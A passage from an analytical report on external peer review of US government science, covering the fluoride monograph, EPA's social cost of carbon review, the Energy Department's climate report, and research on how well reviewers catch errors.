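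The answer to the most serious criticism is less satisfactory. NTP removed the hazard classification, although the committee had asked it to argue for the conclusion more clearly, not to withdraw it. The Fluoride Action Network complained in *Unprecedented move by NTP to issue incomplete report* that reaching such a conclusion had been the purpose of the project. NTP also removed the meta-analysis to publish it separately and postponed replying to the comments on it. It agreed that most of the evidence came from high exposures and pointed out that both drafts had called the findings at or below 1.5 milligrams "unclear". It didn't say whether it would add the statement the committee wanted on low exposures.

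### The later reviews and the final text

Five other experts reviewed the new version instead of the Academies committee. The American Dental Association's representative, Howard Pollick, later accused NTP of abandoning the Academies for a panel it had picked itself. New reviewers can notice things the committee missed, but the committee was best placed to say whether NTP had met its objections.

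NTP's staff seem to have thought they were finished, since their April 2022 reply refers to the "final" monograph. Woychik delayed publication because experts across the health department had sent many comments. In October 2022, a working group of ten began examining NTP's replies. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Summary Minutes* (2023), the group's job was to judge whether each of 466 replies was adequate, not to review the science again.

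| Document | Replies | Adequate | Adequate, with suggestions | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monograph | 325 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Meta-analysis | 141 | 43% | 22% | 35% |

About 40 replies on the monograph and 50 on the meta-analysis therefore fell short. Stephanie Engel, a member of the group, warned that the higher count did not necessarily mean the meta-analysis was the worse document, because the comments on it had been more specific. The group was only partly external, because two members worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of NTP's three parent agencies.

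The working group didn't know who had written the comments, which helped it judge each one on its merits but also hid whether an objection came from an independent expert or from an agency that promotes fluoridation. NTP, by contrast, posted letters from dentists and campaigners under their names. Hiding the names from the working group and publishing them afterwards would have been better.

Publishing the group's report exposed a mistake by the reviewers themselves. The meta-analysis gave the average difference between children with higher and lower exposure as −0.46 standard deviations. The group read this as about half an IQ point and told NTP to replace an example based on a five-point drop. Paul Connett of the Fluoride Action Network pointed out that a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the difference was about seven points. The group admitted the error and proposed deleting the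 passage less than two weeks later. Connett had an obvious interest in the larger number, but anyone could check his arithmetic. (The group's chair noted that reviewers had questioned whether this conversion is appropriate across such different studies.)

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* finally came out in August 2024. A medical journal published the meta-analysis in January 2025.

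| | Earlier drafts | Final text | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion | Fluoride is a presumed hazard (2019 and 2020) | Moderate confidence that higher exposure, such as water above 1.5 mg per litre, is linked to lower IQ in children | The Academies wanted a better argument |
| Lower exposures | Findings inconsistent and unclear (2019 and 2020) | More studies needed | The Academies wanted an explicit limit |
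| Latest studies covered | May 2020 (2022 draft) | October 2023 | The working group wanted the monograph and meta-analysis to cover the same period |
| Title | "Health Effects" (to 2022) | "Neurodevelopment and Cognition" | The working group wanted "associations" instead of "effects" |

The National Toxicology Program's *Fluoride Exposure* page now includes the statement about fluoridation. It says that the review wasn't designed to assess fluoridated water alone and that there were too few data to tell whether 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre affects IQ.

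### Whether the reviews corrected the report or delayed it

Supporters of fluoridation mostly think the review corrected an overstated report. Johnny Johnson, president of the American Fluoridation Society, said in Dentistry Today that NTP "realized correctly" that it should drop the hazard classification, though he too criticised NTP for moving away from review by the Academies. Pollick told the advisory board that ordinary readers would struggle to see that the findings concerned exposures more than double the recommended level.

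Opponents say the later reviews delayed a sound finding. Michael Connett, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a fluoridation lawsuit, told the board that the report had passed external review by May 2022, and that the CDC's oral health division and the government's dental research institute then persuaded health department leaders to stop it. He said the judge had put the case on hold to wait for the report. Paul Connett (2023) called the episode a "blatant attempt" at suppression. According to the minutes, Woychik first discussed a working group in February 2022. If that date is correct, he was considering further review before the planned release in May. That doesn't rule out pressure from the agencies, and the minutes don't establish his motives.

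The documents support the first view of the Academies' reviews and largely support the second view of what came later. The Academies got NTP to search the Chinese literature properly and test its conclusion with a meta-analysis. The working group's changes were useful but smaller, and its chair told the board that the group's feedback was mostly about uncertainty, clarity and context rather than errors. The central result hardly changed. A speaker at the May 2023 meeting said NTP had found the link in 18 of the 19 best studies, and the final text gives the same count.

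NTP released the report 27 months later than planned, and it didn't need to keep the draft private for so long. OMB lets agencies release a draft for review if it carries a notice that it isn't agency policy. NTP could have published the 2022 draft that way, with the objections and its replies attached, while the working group did its job. The draft became public before the final version, but according to the Fluoride Action Network's *Suppressed US Government Report Finding Fluoride Can Reduce Children's IQ Made Public*, that took an agreement in a lawsuit against EPA.

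## Two climate reports and their reviews, step by step

EPA took its new estimates of the cost of greenhouse gas emissions through nearly every step described so far and published a document for most of those steps. Two years later, the Energy Department released a report on climate science by five authors whom the energy secretary had chosen. Unnamed people from the department and its laboratories had reviewed it before its release. Environmental groups mostly welcomed EPA's figures and attacked the Energy Department's report, so comparing the two is a good test of whether a reader can apply the same standards regardless of which work she likes.

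### What EPA was estimating

The social cost of a greenhouse gas is the dollar value of the net harm from emitting one more metric ton of it in a given year. Agencies use it to compare a regulation's cost with the damage it prevents. EPA's central estimate for carbon dioxide is $210 a ton for emissions in 2024, in 2020 dollars, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school. The government's interim figure had been about $50. With EPA's estimate, the benefits of a rule that prevents a million tons of emissions would be valued at $210 million instead of about $50 million, enough to change whether many rules look worthwhile.

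EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) sets out four steps. EPA projects population, income and emissions as far as the year 2300, then uses a simple climate model to estimate the resulting warming. "Damage functions" estimate the harm from that warming in dollars, and discounting converts future harm into today's value. The discount rate matters a great deal because much of the harm is far in the future. At a constant 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, but at 2% it counts as about $14. The government's earlier central rate was 3%, while EPA's new one starts near 2% and falls slowly over time.

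EPA took most of this from outside sources. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, supplied the projections and one of the three damage functions. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group, supplied another, and the third pools older published estimates. The overall design came from a National Academies committee, which in 2017 had recommended some changes for the near term and others for later.

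### From 60 candidates to seven reviewers

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 January to 15 February 2022 | The public nominates reviewers |
| 11 November 2022 | EPA releases the draft and names 14 candidates |
| 1 December 2022 | Comments on the candidates close |
| 20 December 2022 | Date of the charge |
| 29 March 2023 | The reviewers meet in public for two hours |
| 4 May 2023 | Date of the contractor's report with the reviewers' comments |
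| November 2023 | Date of EPA's final report |
| 2 December 2023 | EPA announces its response document |

EPA hired a contractor, Versar, to run the review. According to Versar's *External Letter Peer Review of Technical Support Document* (2023), the firm considered 60 people from the 21-day public call and its own search. It cut the list to 15, nine of them public nominees, then lost one whose conflict-of-interest status changed. EPA published the names and backgrounds of the remaining 14 and invited comments on them, which few agencies do. The most substantive of the ten comments asked for strong climate scientists alongside environmental economists, and Versar says it gave weight to this. The final seven reviewers were five economists and two climate scientists.

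EPA called this a letter review, but the reviewers also met, as a panel would, and heard one another's views before revising their separate comments. The EPA (2023) announcement lists one public meeting, from 1 to 3 pm, or about 17 minutes per reviewer. The written comments were clearly the main product. Versar published them under the reviewers' names, arranged by question and then again by reviewer.

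Because the reviewers wrote separate comments, the record also shows a disagreement that a joint report might have obscured. Maureen Cropper, an economist at the University of Maryland, wrote that EPA had carried out all of the Academies' short-term recommendations. Catherine Kling, an economist at Cornell, wrote that the Academies had also wanted damages broken down by region and shown in physical as well as monetary units, and that EPA had done little or none of this. EPA answered that this was one of the longer-term recommendations. Readers can check who is right in the 2017 report.

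### What EPA asked them

The charge from EPA (2022) has questions on each of the four steps, the overall design, and a few other matters, such as attitudes to risk. It passes the earlier check for a narrow charge because it includes a question on the discount rate, which Wagner called the largest single influence on the result. Only four of the seven reviewers gave a view on that question, and the other three had nothing to add or left it to colleagues.

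The weakness is how EPA framed the questions. EPA said it was "primarily interested" in how well its choices used the best research to fulfil the Academies' near-term advice, and its first question on every topic asked whether the new method improved on the old one. Most reviewers who answered said yes, and they were probably right, since the old method relied on models with outdated climate science. But a method can be much better than its predecessor and still be too uncertain for an agency's intended use. Later questions did ask for better alternatives and longer-term improvements, and Versar's format included a section for general impressions, where reviewers put some of their most serious criticisms.

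EPA also dated the charge more than five weeks after it published the list of candidates, which reverses the order OMB advises. Nothing suggests that EPA tailored its questions to the candidates, and its call for nominations had already listed the kinds of expertise the agency wanted. But EPA could have removed any doubt by releasing the charge with the draft in November.

A later request from EPA had more effect. Karen Fisher-Vanden, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, notes that at the reviewers' second meeting EPA asked them to separate comments for this report from comments for a future one. This helps an agency with a deadline, but it also gives the agency a reason to put off the comments that are hard to address.

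### The panel's ties

EPA's *Details of External Peer Review Panel Process* includes a short biography of each reviewer, and the biographies show several relevant ties.

| Reviewer | Tie |
|---|---|
| Michael Oppenheimer | Science adviser to the Environmental Defense Fund, and formerly its chief scientist |
| Gernot Wagner | Formerly an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund |
| Maureen Cropper | Co-chaired the Academies committee whose advice the draft followed; senior fellow at Resources for the Future |
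| Catherine Kling | University fellow at Resources for the Future; ten years on EPA's Science Advisory Board |

Chris Forest, a climate scientist at Pennsylvania State University, mentions in his comments that he also served on the Academies committee, but his biography omits this.

Oppenheimer's and Wagner's links to the Environmental Defense Fund are the easiest to attack, because the group campaigns for strict limits on emissions. But the fund did not produce the estimates and had no obvious financial stake in them. Under the distinctions drawn earlier, these links raise a question of balance and perhaps of appearance. Both were among the draft's sharpest critics and wanted EPA to count more harm.

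Cropper's ties matter more because they connect her to the work under review. In the charge, reviewers were asked whether EPA had followed her committee's advice. She was very well placed to explain what the committee had meant, but less likely to notice if the advice itself was mistaken. She also says in her comments that committee members developed the climate model EPA used. EPA had taken its projections and a damage function from an institute where she and Kling held titles. It is unclear from the biographies whether those titles came with pay.

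The reviewers' publications show another tie. Wagner's reference list includes a 2021 article that he and Cropper wrote with David Anthoff, James Stock and others. Anthoff and Stock also co-wrote the paper behind the Resources for the Future damage function. Joint authors are common in a small field, and one shared article among nine people is a weak tie, but it would still have been worth mentioning in the biographies.

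Versar screened the candidates and concluded that the seven had no conflict of interest and no appearance of partiality. The finding of no conflict is defensible, since none of the published ties is a clear financial stake in the result. The finding of no apparent partiality is hard to accept for Cropper, given her role on the Academies committee. Versar gave no reasons for either finding. It had seven other candidates on the public list, and could have asked Cropper to explain the committee's intentions to the panel without making her a member. If Versar thought no one else could fill her place, it should have explained why.

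The panel also lacked a strong sceptic. None of the seven argued that EPA's central figure was too high, although Wolfram Schlenker, an economist at Columbia, thought the method might underestimate people's ability to adapt. Schlenker reports that several critical public comments stressed the cost to local natural gas producers, and that others doubted whether the estimates were defensible. He replied that using no figure amounts to using zero. That is a good answer to people who want no estimate, but it doesn't address those who want a lower one. Fisher-Vanden gathered from the public comments she read that some people with relevant expertise felt excluded. She also noticed that some of the people who worked on the Academies' recommendations later produced the new estimates. EPA replied by describing its literature review and its opportunities for comment, but didn't address the overlap.

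A producer's business interests don't entitle it to a seat, for the reasons given in the discussion of fishermen. An economist who had published arguments for a higher discount rate or a smaller estimate of damages would have had a stronger claim to one. One such person among seven would have tested the draft harder and left its opponents with less to complain about.

### Three criticisms and what became of them

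EPA's response lists every comment with the reviewer's name and a reply. Many replies are just "Thank you", which is reasonable when the comment is praise. Three of the more substantive criticisms had quite different results.

EPA's draft called its estimates "conservative", meaning that they were probably too low. Kling pointed out that a cautious person might use the same word for a high estimate. She also distinguished leaving out damage that nobody can yet measure from aiming low on purpose. Benefit-cost analysis needs the average expected harm, so a deliberately low figure is the wrong input. Kling wanted EPA to admit the omissions early and clearly, and Wagner suggested the word "partial".

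EPA agreed. It removed "conservative" everywhere except in quotations and said it had put the admission into the first paragraph of the summary. In the final report, that paragraph does call the estimates "a partial accounting of climate change impacts", and the same sentence adds that they likely understate the benefit of cutting emissions. One reviewer, Fisher-Vanden, was less sure and had written that the omissions could move the figures in either direction. EPA responded by expanding its discussion of why the estimates are probably too low and citing research in which feedbacks raise the damage. EPA may well be right, but the first paragraph does not mention her doubt.

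Oppenheimer called the number of harms that EPA had not yet included "rather startling". He objected especially to the treatment of rising seas, where the model assumes that coastal communities everywhere foresee the rise and choose the cheapest defence. He wanted a plausible upper limit for the harms that EPA could not estimate properly, such as damage from intense rain. Wagner complained that the draft cited research on tipping points (large, possibly irreversible changes in the climate system) without using its results. He said that including them would raise the social cost of carbon by 27% to 43%. On a figure of $210, that would add $57 to $90.

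EPA declined to add any of this to its estimates. It rejected "ad hoc multipliers" for missing harms and said it was trying to estimate the expected value, not the limits. It did add more discussion of omitted damage and a new appendix on uncertainty, both listed in the final report's contents.

The explanation is a good reason to keep a guess at the worst case out of the central estimate, but a less convincing reason to leave an upper figure out of the report altogether. As a compromise, Schlenker had suggested that EPA keep tipping points out of the main numbers but show their effect in a separate calculation. EPA responded with more discussion but no number. In its reply about coasts, EPA says that it wants the expected value, yet admits that its optimistic assumption leads to an underestimate. It defends the assumption by saying that it lacked the evidence to support an alternative.

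**Averaging the damage functions.** EPA calculated the social cost with each of the three damage functions and averaged the results. Wagner questioned whether this made sense when the functions cover different kinds of harm. Suppose, for example, that one function estimates $70 of harm to health and $30 to crops, and another estimates $70 to health and $30 to workers' productivity. The average is $100, but the total harm to health, crops and productivity is $130.

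EPA replied that the three functions give fairly similar totals, so other ways of combining them would produce similar results. It also said that one function divides the world into about 25,000 regions and needs too much computing power to merge with the others, and that a more formal method would have to wait for a future update. The final report still uses the average.

This answers part of the criticism. If the totals are similar, it makes little difference whether EPA averages them, weights them or picks one at random, as Wagner proposed elsewhere in his comments. But if the functions measure different harms and some of those harms should be added, the average can be too low even when the totals are similar. In the example, both functions give exactly $100 and the average is $30 too low. A follow-up question from Wagner would have revealed this problem, but EPA's published process ended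 with its own reply.

EPA gave better replies to other comments. Schlenker noticed that one damage function showed more harm than another at every temperature in a chart for 2100, yet produced a lower social cost of carbon. EPA explained that the social cost depends on how much damage each additional bit of warming adds, not on the total damage. It also redrew the chart with a common scale, as he had asked.

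### Whether the review changed the estimates

EPA says in its response that it kept the same core method in the final report as in the draft because much of the feedback concerned longer-term research or asked for clearer explanation. This describes the comments fairly, but EPA had asked the reviewers to sort them that way.

A review can confirm that work is good, so an unchanged method doesn't prove that the review failed. All seven reviewers supported the draft's general approach, and four called the draft a major advance in almost those words. The weight this confirmation deserves depends on how closely the reviewers could inspect the model, and two of them had doubts.

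Kling wrote that much of the analysis was "not sufficiently documented for careful review". Fisher-Vanden had to read several other papers and a user manual to find out how the projections fed into one of the damage functions. She found that the researchers had matched each projection with a weighted average of older scenarios instead of using it directly, and she thought this could bias the results. She asked several times for a detailed technical document and wondered whether the panel had enough time to read the supporting material.

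EPA expanded its explanations and a footnote, and added that the section was an overview, with details in the cited sources. Fisher-Vanden had complained about having to piece those same sources together. EPA didn't answer the point about time. The computer code was public, which Wagner appreciated, but reviewers were told in the charge only that they could consult it "if helpful". Asking one reviewer to run the main estimate and follow the calculation through would have taken little effort and shown whether the documentation was good enough.

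### What has happened to the estimates since 2025

Despite the review, a new administration restricted the use of the estimates. On 20 January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had recommended earlier values and withdrew its work. He also told EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. In May 2025 OMB instructed agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. EPA had published its 2023 figures separately from the interagency group's, but under OMB's instruction agencies can rarely use them in new federal rules.

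These were policy decisions, and they don't show that the reviewers missed an error. A government can decide not to use a well-reviewed estimate. If it gives a scientific reason, such as too much uncertainty, that reason deserves the same scrutiny as the estimate.

### The Energy Department's report

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, wanted a report that would challenge the usual account of climate science. He chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for doubting parts of that account. They started in early April 2025 and had until 28 May to deliver a draft for internal review. The Department of Energy released their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, on 29 July. The same day, EPA cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal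 basis for many of its climate rules.

The five authors concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also argued that estimates of the social cost of carbon depend so heavily on assumptions that they provide little independent information. EPA's reviewers would have agreed about the importance of the assumptions but not about the conclusion.

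The reviewers worked for the department, which had commissioned the report, or for the national laboratories it funds. The authors thanked them as a group without naming them, and the department released the report without their comments or a reply to them. Readers therefore couldn't tell what the reviewers specialised in, what they had objected to, or whether the authors had changed anything important. A government report this controversial seems to belong in the OMB Bulletin's upper tier, which almost completely bars an agency's own scientists from serving as reviewers and requires a published response.

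The department opened a 30-day public comment period after the release. More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, used it to submit a critique of over 400 pages, in which they called the report biased and full of errors. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist whose research the report cited, complained that it used a single chart from a paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on climate models, although the paper had found that the models performed well. An outside reviewer who knew that paper would probably have caught this before publication.

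The critique did much of what an external review does, but the critics chose themselves, and many of them had good reason to oppose EPA's proposal. They also commented after another agency had relied on the report, timing that OMB warns against.

### The department's and the authors' case

Wright argued that official assessments had neglected respectable doubts, and that a small group could put them before the public. In his foreword, he said he had chosen the authors for their rigour and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions. The authors said they had accepted on the condition that nobody in government would edit their work. They said the department had kept its word. They acknowledged that the short timetable prevented a comprehensive review. They had deliberately picked topics they thought recent assessments had played down.

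This argument is partly right. A government may commission a dissenting report, and such a report need not give equal space to the majority view. Freedom from political editing is also valuable, but it does not protect readers from the authors' mistakes. Work that sets out to correct a one-sided picture particularly needs reviewers from the other side, because its authors have already decided which evidence to emphasise. The department could have published signed reviews beside the report without changing a word of the authors' conclusions.

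### What the court decided

The Environmental Defense Fund, the group with ties to two of EPA's reviewers, sued the department in August 2025 together with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The two groups argued that the five authors were an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings, public records and a fair balance of viewpoints. The department dissolved the committee in early September and argued that this left the court nothing to decide. In January 2026 William Young, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had violated the Act.

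The ruling concerned how the department had set up and run the group of authors. It did not settle whether their science was right or whether the internal reviewers had done a good job. The department could have complied with the Act by giving the group a charter, balancing its membership and opening its meetings to the public, and still released the report after a review by unnamed people from the department and its laboratories. Signed comments on the draft from seven independent experts would have made the review much stronger, but the department would still have broken the Act if the five authors had worked in private.

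The ruling therefore doesn't prove that the report is wrong, but it is more than a technicality, because the Act requires balance to prevent an official from choosing only advisers who agree with him. Arguments against the report's science have to be based on the critics' detailed objections, and arguments against its review on what the department left unpublished.

| | EPA's social cost estimates | Energy Department's climate report |
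|---|---|---|
| Selection | A contractor chose seven outside reviewers from 14 publicly named candidates | Reviewers came from the department and its laboratories; the secretary chose the authors |
| Conflicts | Biographies published; contractor found no conflict but gave no reasons | No information on the reviewers' ties released with the report |
| Charge | Published; broad, but centred on the Academies' advice and on improvement over the old method | None released with the report |
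| Publication | Every comment published under the reviewer's name | Neither names nor comments released with the report |
| Response | Reply to each comment; wording changed, core method unchanged | No reply to the reviewers released with the report |

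## What is known about whether external review improves the work

EPA's reviewers left the core method of its climate estimates unchanged, which could mean the method was good or the review was too weak to find its faults. Research on external review rarely shows which explanation is right in such cases. The evidence includes good experiments with medical journal reviewers, a comparison of fisheries systems, a count of how one agency treated its reviewers' advice, and many case histories. But no study seems to have compared government models that had external review with similar models that didn't.

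### What "works" could mean

Review could improve a model or evaluation in several ways, and the obvious measure of each can mislead.

| Possible benefit | What a researcher could count | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | Mistakes that reviewers report | Nobody knows how many they missed |
| Conclusions changed | Differences between the draft and final text | A good draft needs few changes, and some changes make it worse |
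| Uncertainty better stated | Wider ranges and more caveats | A wide range can be as arbitrary as a narrow one |
| Decisions upheld | Lawsuits the agency wins | Judges often defer to agencies on science |
| Trust gained | Opinions of the people affected | People tend to trust a review that agrees with them |

Measuring any of these benefits properly requires knowing how the same work would have turned out without review. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work doesn't solve this, because agencies send their most disputed work to reviewers. Reviewed rules might lose in court more often than others even if review helped them. Review can also help before it starts, since a contractor who expects outsiders to run the code has a reason to check it first.

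An agency can estimate how many errors its reviewers missed. Suppose two reviewers work separately, one finding 12 errors and the other 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If she found half of all the errors, there are about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. Fisheries scientists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The method works only if the reviewers write down their findings before they talk to each other.

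### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Neither requiring reviewers to sign their reports nor hiding the authors' names from them made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers who didn't know they were in a study did not perform significantly differently from those who did.

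This weakens one argument for signed comments, that people read more carefully when their name is on the review.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest experiment, in which 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, each received three papers. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

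Training reviewers helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarized ten trials in 2023. Only one, apparently the same BMJ experiment, counted the errors reviewers found. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, but Cochrane has little confidence in that difference.

*Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* describes several studies that tested reviewers with deliberately planted errors. No reviewer found every error, and some found none. Reviewers also miss flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

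Using several reviewers should help, but less than it would if all errors were equally easy to find. If every reviewer had a 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, one reviewer would find 2.7 on average and three would find 5.9 between them. Suppose instead that three of the errors are easy, with a 60% chance of being found, and six are hard, with a 15% chance. One reviewer would still find 2.7 on average, but three would find only 5.1 between them, because they would often find the same easy ones. Choosing reviewers with different skills can reduce this overlap, since an error that is hard for an economist to find may be easy for a programmer.

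Agency reviewers often work under better conditions than journal reviewers. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, whereas the pollock reviewers could work for up to ten days. Agency reviewers may also have the data and code.

On the other hand, a government model is usually much larger than a journal article, and reviewers may not use the access they are given. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns against regulation, argues that reviewers of regulatory science seldom examine the data closely and almost never repeat the work, because they lack time and money. The firm has an interest in saying so, but its description fits EPA's climate review fairly well. An agency therefore can't use the journal experiments to estimate what share of errors its own reviewers will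 catch, but the experiments do show that qualified people can read a document, approve it and miss most of its errors.

### What the comparison of fisheries systems found

Fisheries agencies have long reviewed models. Brown and colleagues compared how several national and international systems do this, using a 2017 symposium and a questionnaire to each system's representative. The table covers six of the systems outside the United States.

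| System | Usual reviewers | Usual output per year | Additional external review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Invited experts, internal and external | 60–80 management questions | Part of the usual process |
| Australia | Groups that include scientists, industry and managers | 7–10 assessments | 1–3 for disputed assessments |
| New Zealand | Working groups open to affected parties | Over 15 assessments | 3–5 expert panels |
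| Northeast Atlantic | Scientists from another region or discipline | 11–15 assessments | Independent experts on special topics |
| Antarctic | Representatives of member states | 2–6 reviews | Occasional |
| Atlantic tuna | Members of the group that made the assessment | 3–6 stocks | At least one |

They concluded that no system is best everywhere. A thorough review can't also be quick and inexpensive, because understanding a complex model takes time. Other systems share the American centre's difficulty in finding experts who also know local conditions.

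The most useful findings are about what happens after a review. Reviewers complain that agencies ignore their recommendations, so the next panel finds the same faults, while agencies complain that they have to spend scarce time answering trivial or mistaken criticism. New Zealand has a formal way to escalate disagreements between the two. The Marine Stewardship Council asks its reviewers to comment on the replies to their first comments, which EPA's climate review did not do.

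None of this shows that review made a stock estimate more accurate. The people describing the review systems mostly came from within them, and the American fisheries service and the Center for Independent Experts organised the symposium. Michaels and Shivlani used some performance data for the centre, including surveys of client satisfaction, but the client is the agency whose science is under review, and it might be satisfied because the reviewers were good or because they were lenient. Fisheries would suit a better test, because later stock surveys often show whether an earlier estimate was too high or too low.

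### What happens to reviewers' advice

US wildlife law bars federal agencies from damaging "critical habitat", the land or water that a threatened species needs. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposes an area, has outside experts review the proposal, and then issues a final rule. *Critical Habitat and the Role of Peer Review in Government Decisions* (Greenwald, Suckling and Pimm, 2012) checked whether the Service had followed 169 reviews of 42 proposals.

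| Reviewers' advice | Reviews | Followed at least partly | Not followed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add areas | 85 | 4 | 78 | 3 |
| Remove areas | 19 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The Service reduced 34 of the 42 proposals, by an average of 43%. A reviewer had fully supported the cut in only one case.

Greenwald and colleagues infer that the Service didn't take the reviews seriously, and blame the lack of anyone who, like a journal editor, could decide between reviewer and author. The figures don't prove this. The law lets the government leave out an area for economic reasons, so it could accept a reviewer's biology and still reject the recommendation. The reviews also come from a single presidency, during which the department's inspector general documented political interference. Greenwald and Suckling worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which has sued over several of these decisions.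 The difference between the two rows is harder to dismiss, because if the Service had simply been ignoring reviewers, it should have ignored both kinds of advice about equally often.

GAO's *Endangered Species* (2003), a report from Congress's audit office, had found that the Service's practices, including external review, generally ensured that it used the best available science. Both findings could be correct, because an agency can run a proper review and then disregard the reviewers' comments.

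Winning in court isn't good evidence of sound science either. For the Cape Sable seaside sparrow, a bird of the Florida Everglades, three of four reviewers wanted more habitat. The Service instead removed the whole western area, partly because it said that restoring the Everglades would make the area wetter. Pimm obtained the output of the model behind the claim and reports that it showed the area becoming drier. A court upheld the decision anyway, deferring to the Service's expertise. No study seems to have compared how reviewed and unreviewed rules fare in court, and this case suggests that such a comparison would be a poor measure of the science.

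### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known case of a review changing the standing of a government model comes from nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the risk of a serious reactor accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the project and published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary, the part most people read, compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

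There had been too few core meltdowns for the team to estimate their frequency by counting them. Instead, it started from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, listed the safety systems that would then have to fail, and multiplied the probabilities. In a hypothetical example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two pumps fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in 10 million years. But if the same maintenance mistake can disable both pumps, the second might fail one time in ten when the first has failed. All three would then happen together once in a million years, ten times as often.

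After criticism in Congress, the commission appointed seven outside reviewers in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. In their September 1978 report, they said they thought the method was sound and wanted the commission to use it more widely, but they found weaknesses in the data, in some of the statistics, and in the treatment of failures with a common cause. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure the study greatly understated the uncertainty. They also said that the summary described the report poorly and that the calculations were so hard to trace that proper review was difficult.

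In January 1979 the commission accepted these findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, and admitted that the original peer review had been inadequate. It kept the method, which later became a standard tool of nuclear regulation. Two months after the commission's statement, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The commission had already stopped relying on the original probability, though one accident couldn't show whether it was right.

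The review was probably effective for several reasons. The reviewers had more than a year, and their task was broad enough that they could accept the method while rejecting the confidence placed in the number. They included Frank von Hippel, a physicist critical of the industry's safety claims, and Walter Loewenstein of the electric utilities' research institute. Both men signed the report, so neither side could easily dismiss it. The commissioners, rather than Rasmussen's team, replied to the review and told people what they could no longer rely on.

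The panel would not have met every standard described earlier, because one of its seven members, Herbert Kouts, had headed the commission's research office. The review also came three years too late to stop people quoting the original figures. Outsiders had commented on a draft in 1974, but the Lewis group found that the team had answered some of the outsiders' criticisms badly. This is a single case, famous because the review succeeded, so it can't show which of these features was essential.

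### The argument over requiring review

American legal scholars have argued for decades about whether the law should require agencies to have their science reviewed. *In Defense of Regulatory Peer Review* (Ruhl and Salzman, 2006) argues that it should. Ruhl and Salzman worry less about bad research than about agencies overstating how far good research supports a decision.

Their main example is the Klamath basin in Oregon. In 2001 the government cut off farmers' irrigation water to protect endangered fish. A National Academies committee, which included Ruhl, then found "no substantial scientific foundation" for the agencies' conclusions, and the government restored the water in March 2002.

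The example also supports the opposing view. The committee had found only that the evidence was too uncertain to say whether the fish would be safe. Whether fish or farmers should bear the risk was a policy question, but the review made reopening the gates look like a scientific conclusion. That September, tens of thousands of salmon died in the lower river, and scientists disagreed about how much low water contributed.

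Critics object to review for different reasons. Lars Noah, a law professor, argued in *Scientific "Republicanism"* (2000) that lawmakers expected more of peer review than its record in science justified. The advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by Ruhl and Salzman, predicted that review would cause "paralysis by analysis" and give regulated industries an advantage. In a 2007 article on "epistemic drift", Stuart Shapiro and David Guston treated compulsory review as a way for politicians to control agencies, and one that could gradually change what counts as good science.

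Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) found that scientific advisers negotiate with agencies over what counts as adequate evidence, rather than simply checking facts against a neutral standard. This can work well as long as nobody pretends that it is pure science. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner described how agencies present policy choices as science to make them harder to attack. A favourable review can make those choices look even more scientific. In a later article, Wagner questioned whether bad agency science was common enough to need a new remedy.

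The evidence on each side is thin. Ruhl and Salzman surveyed environmental lawyers, who thought it likely that agencies overstate their science and that review slows agencies down, but the survey recorded informed opinion and didn't measure either one. Review has certainly caused delay in some cases, such as the fluoride report, but nobody seems to have measured delay across many reviews. Ruhl and Salzman concede that no study has shown whether review would have caught other cases like the Klamath.

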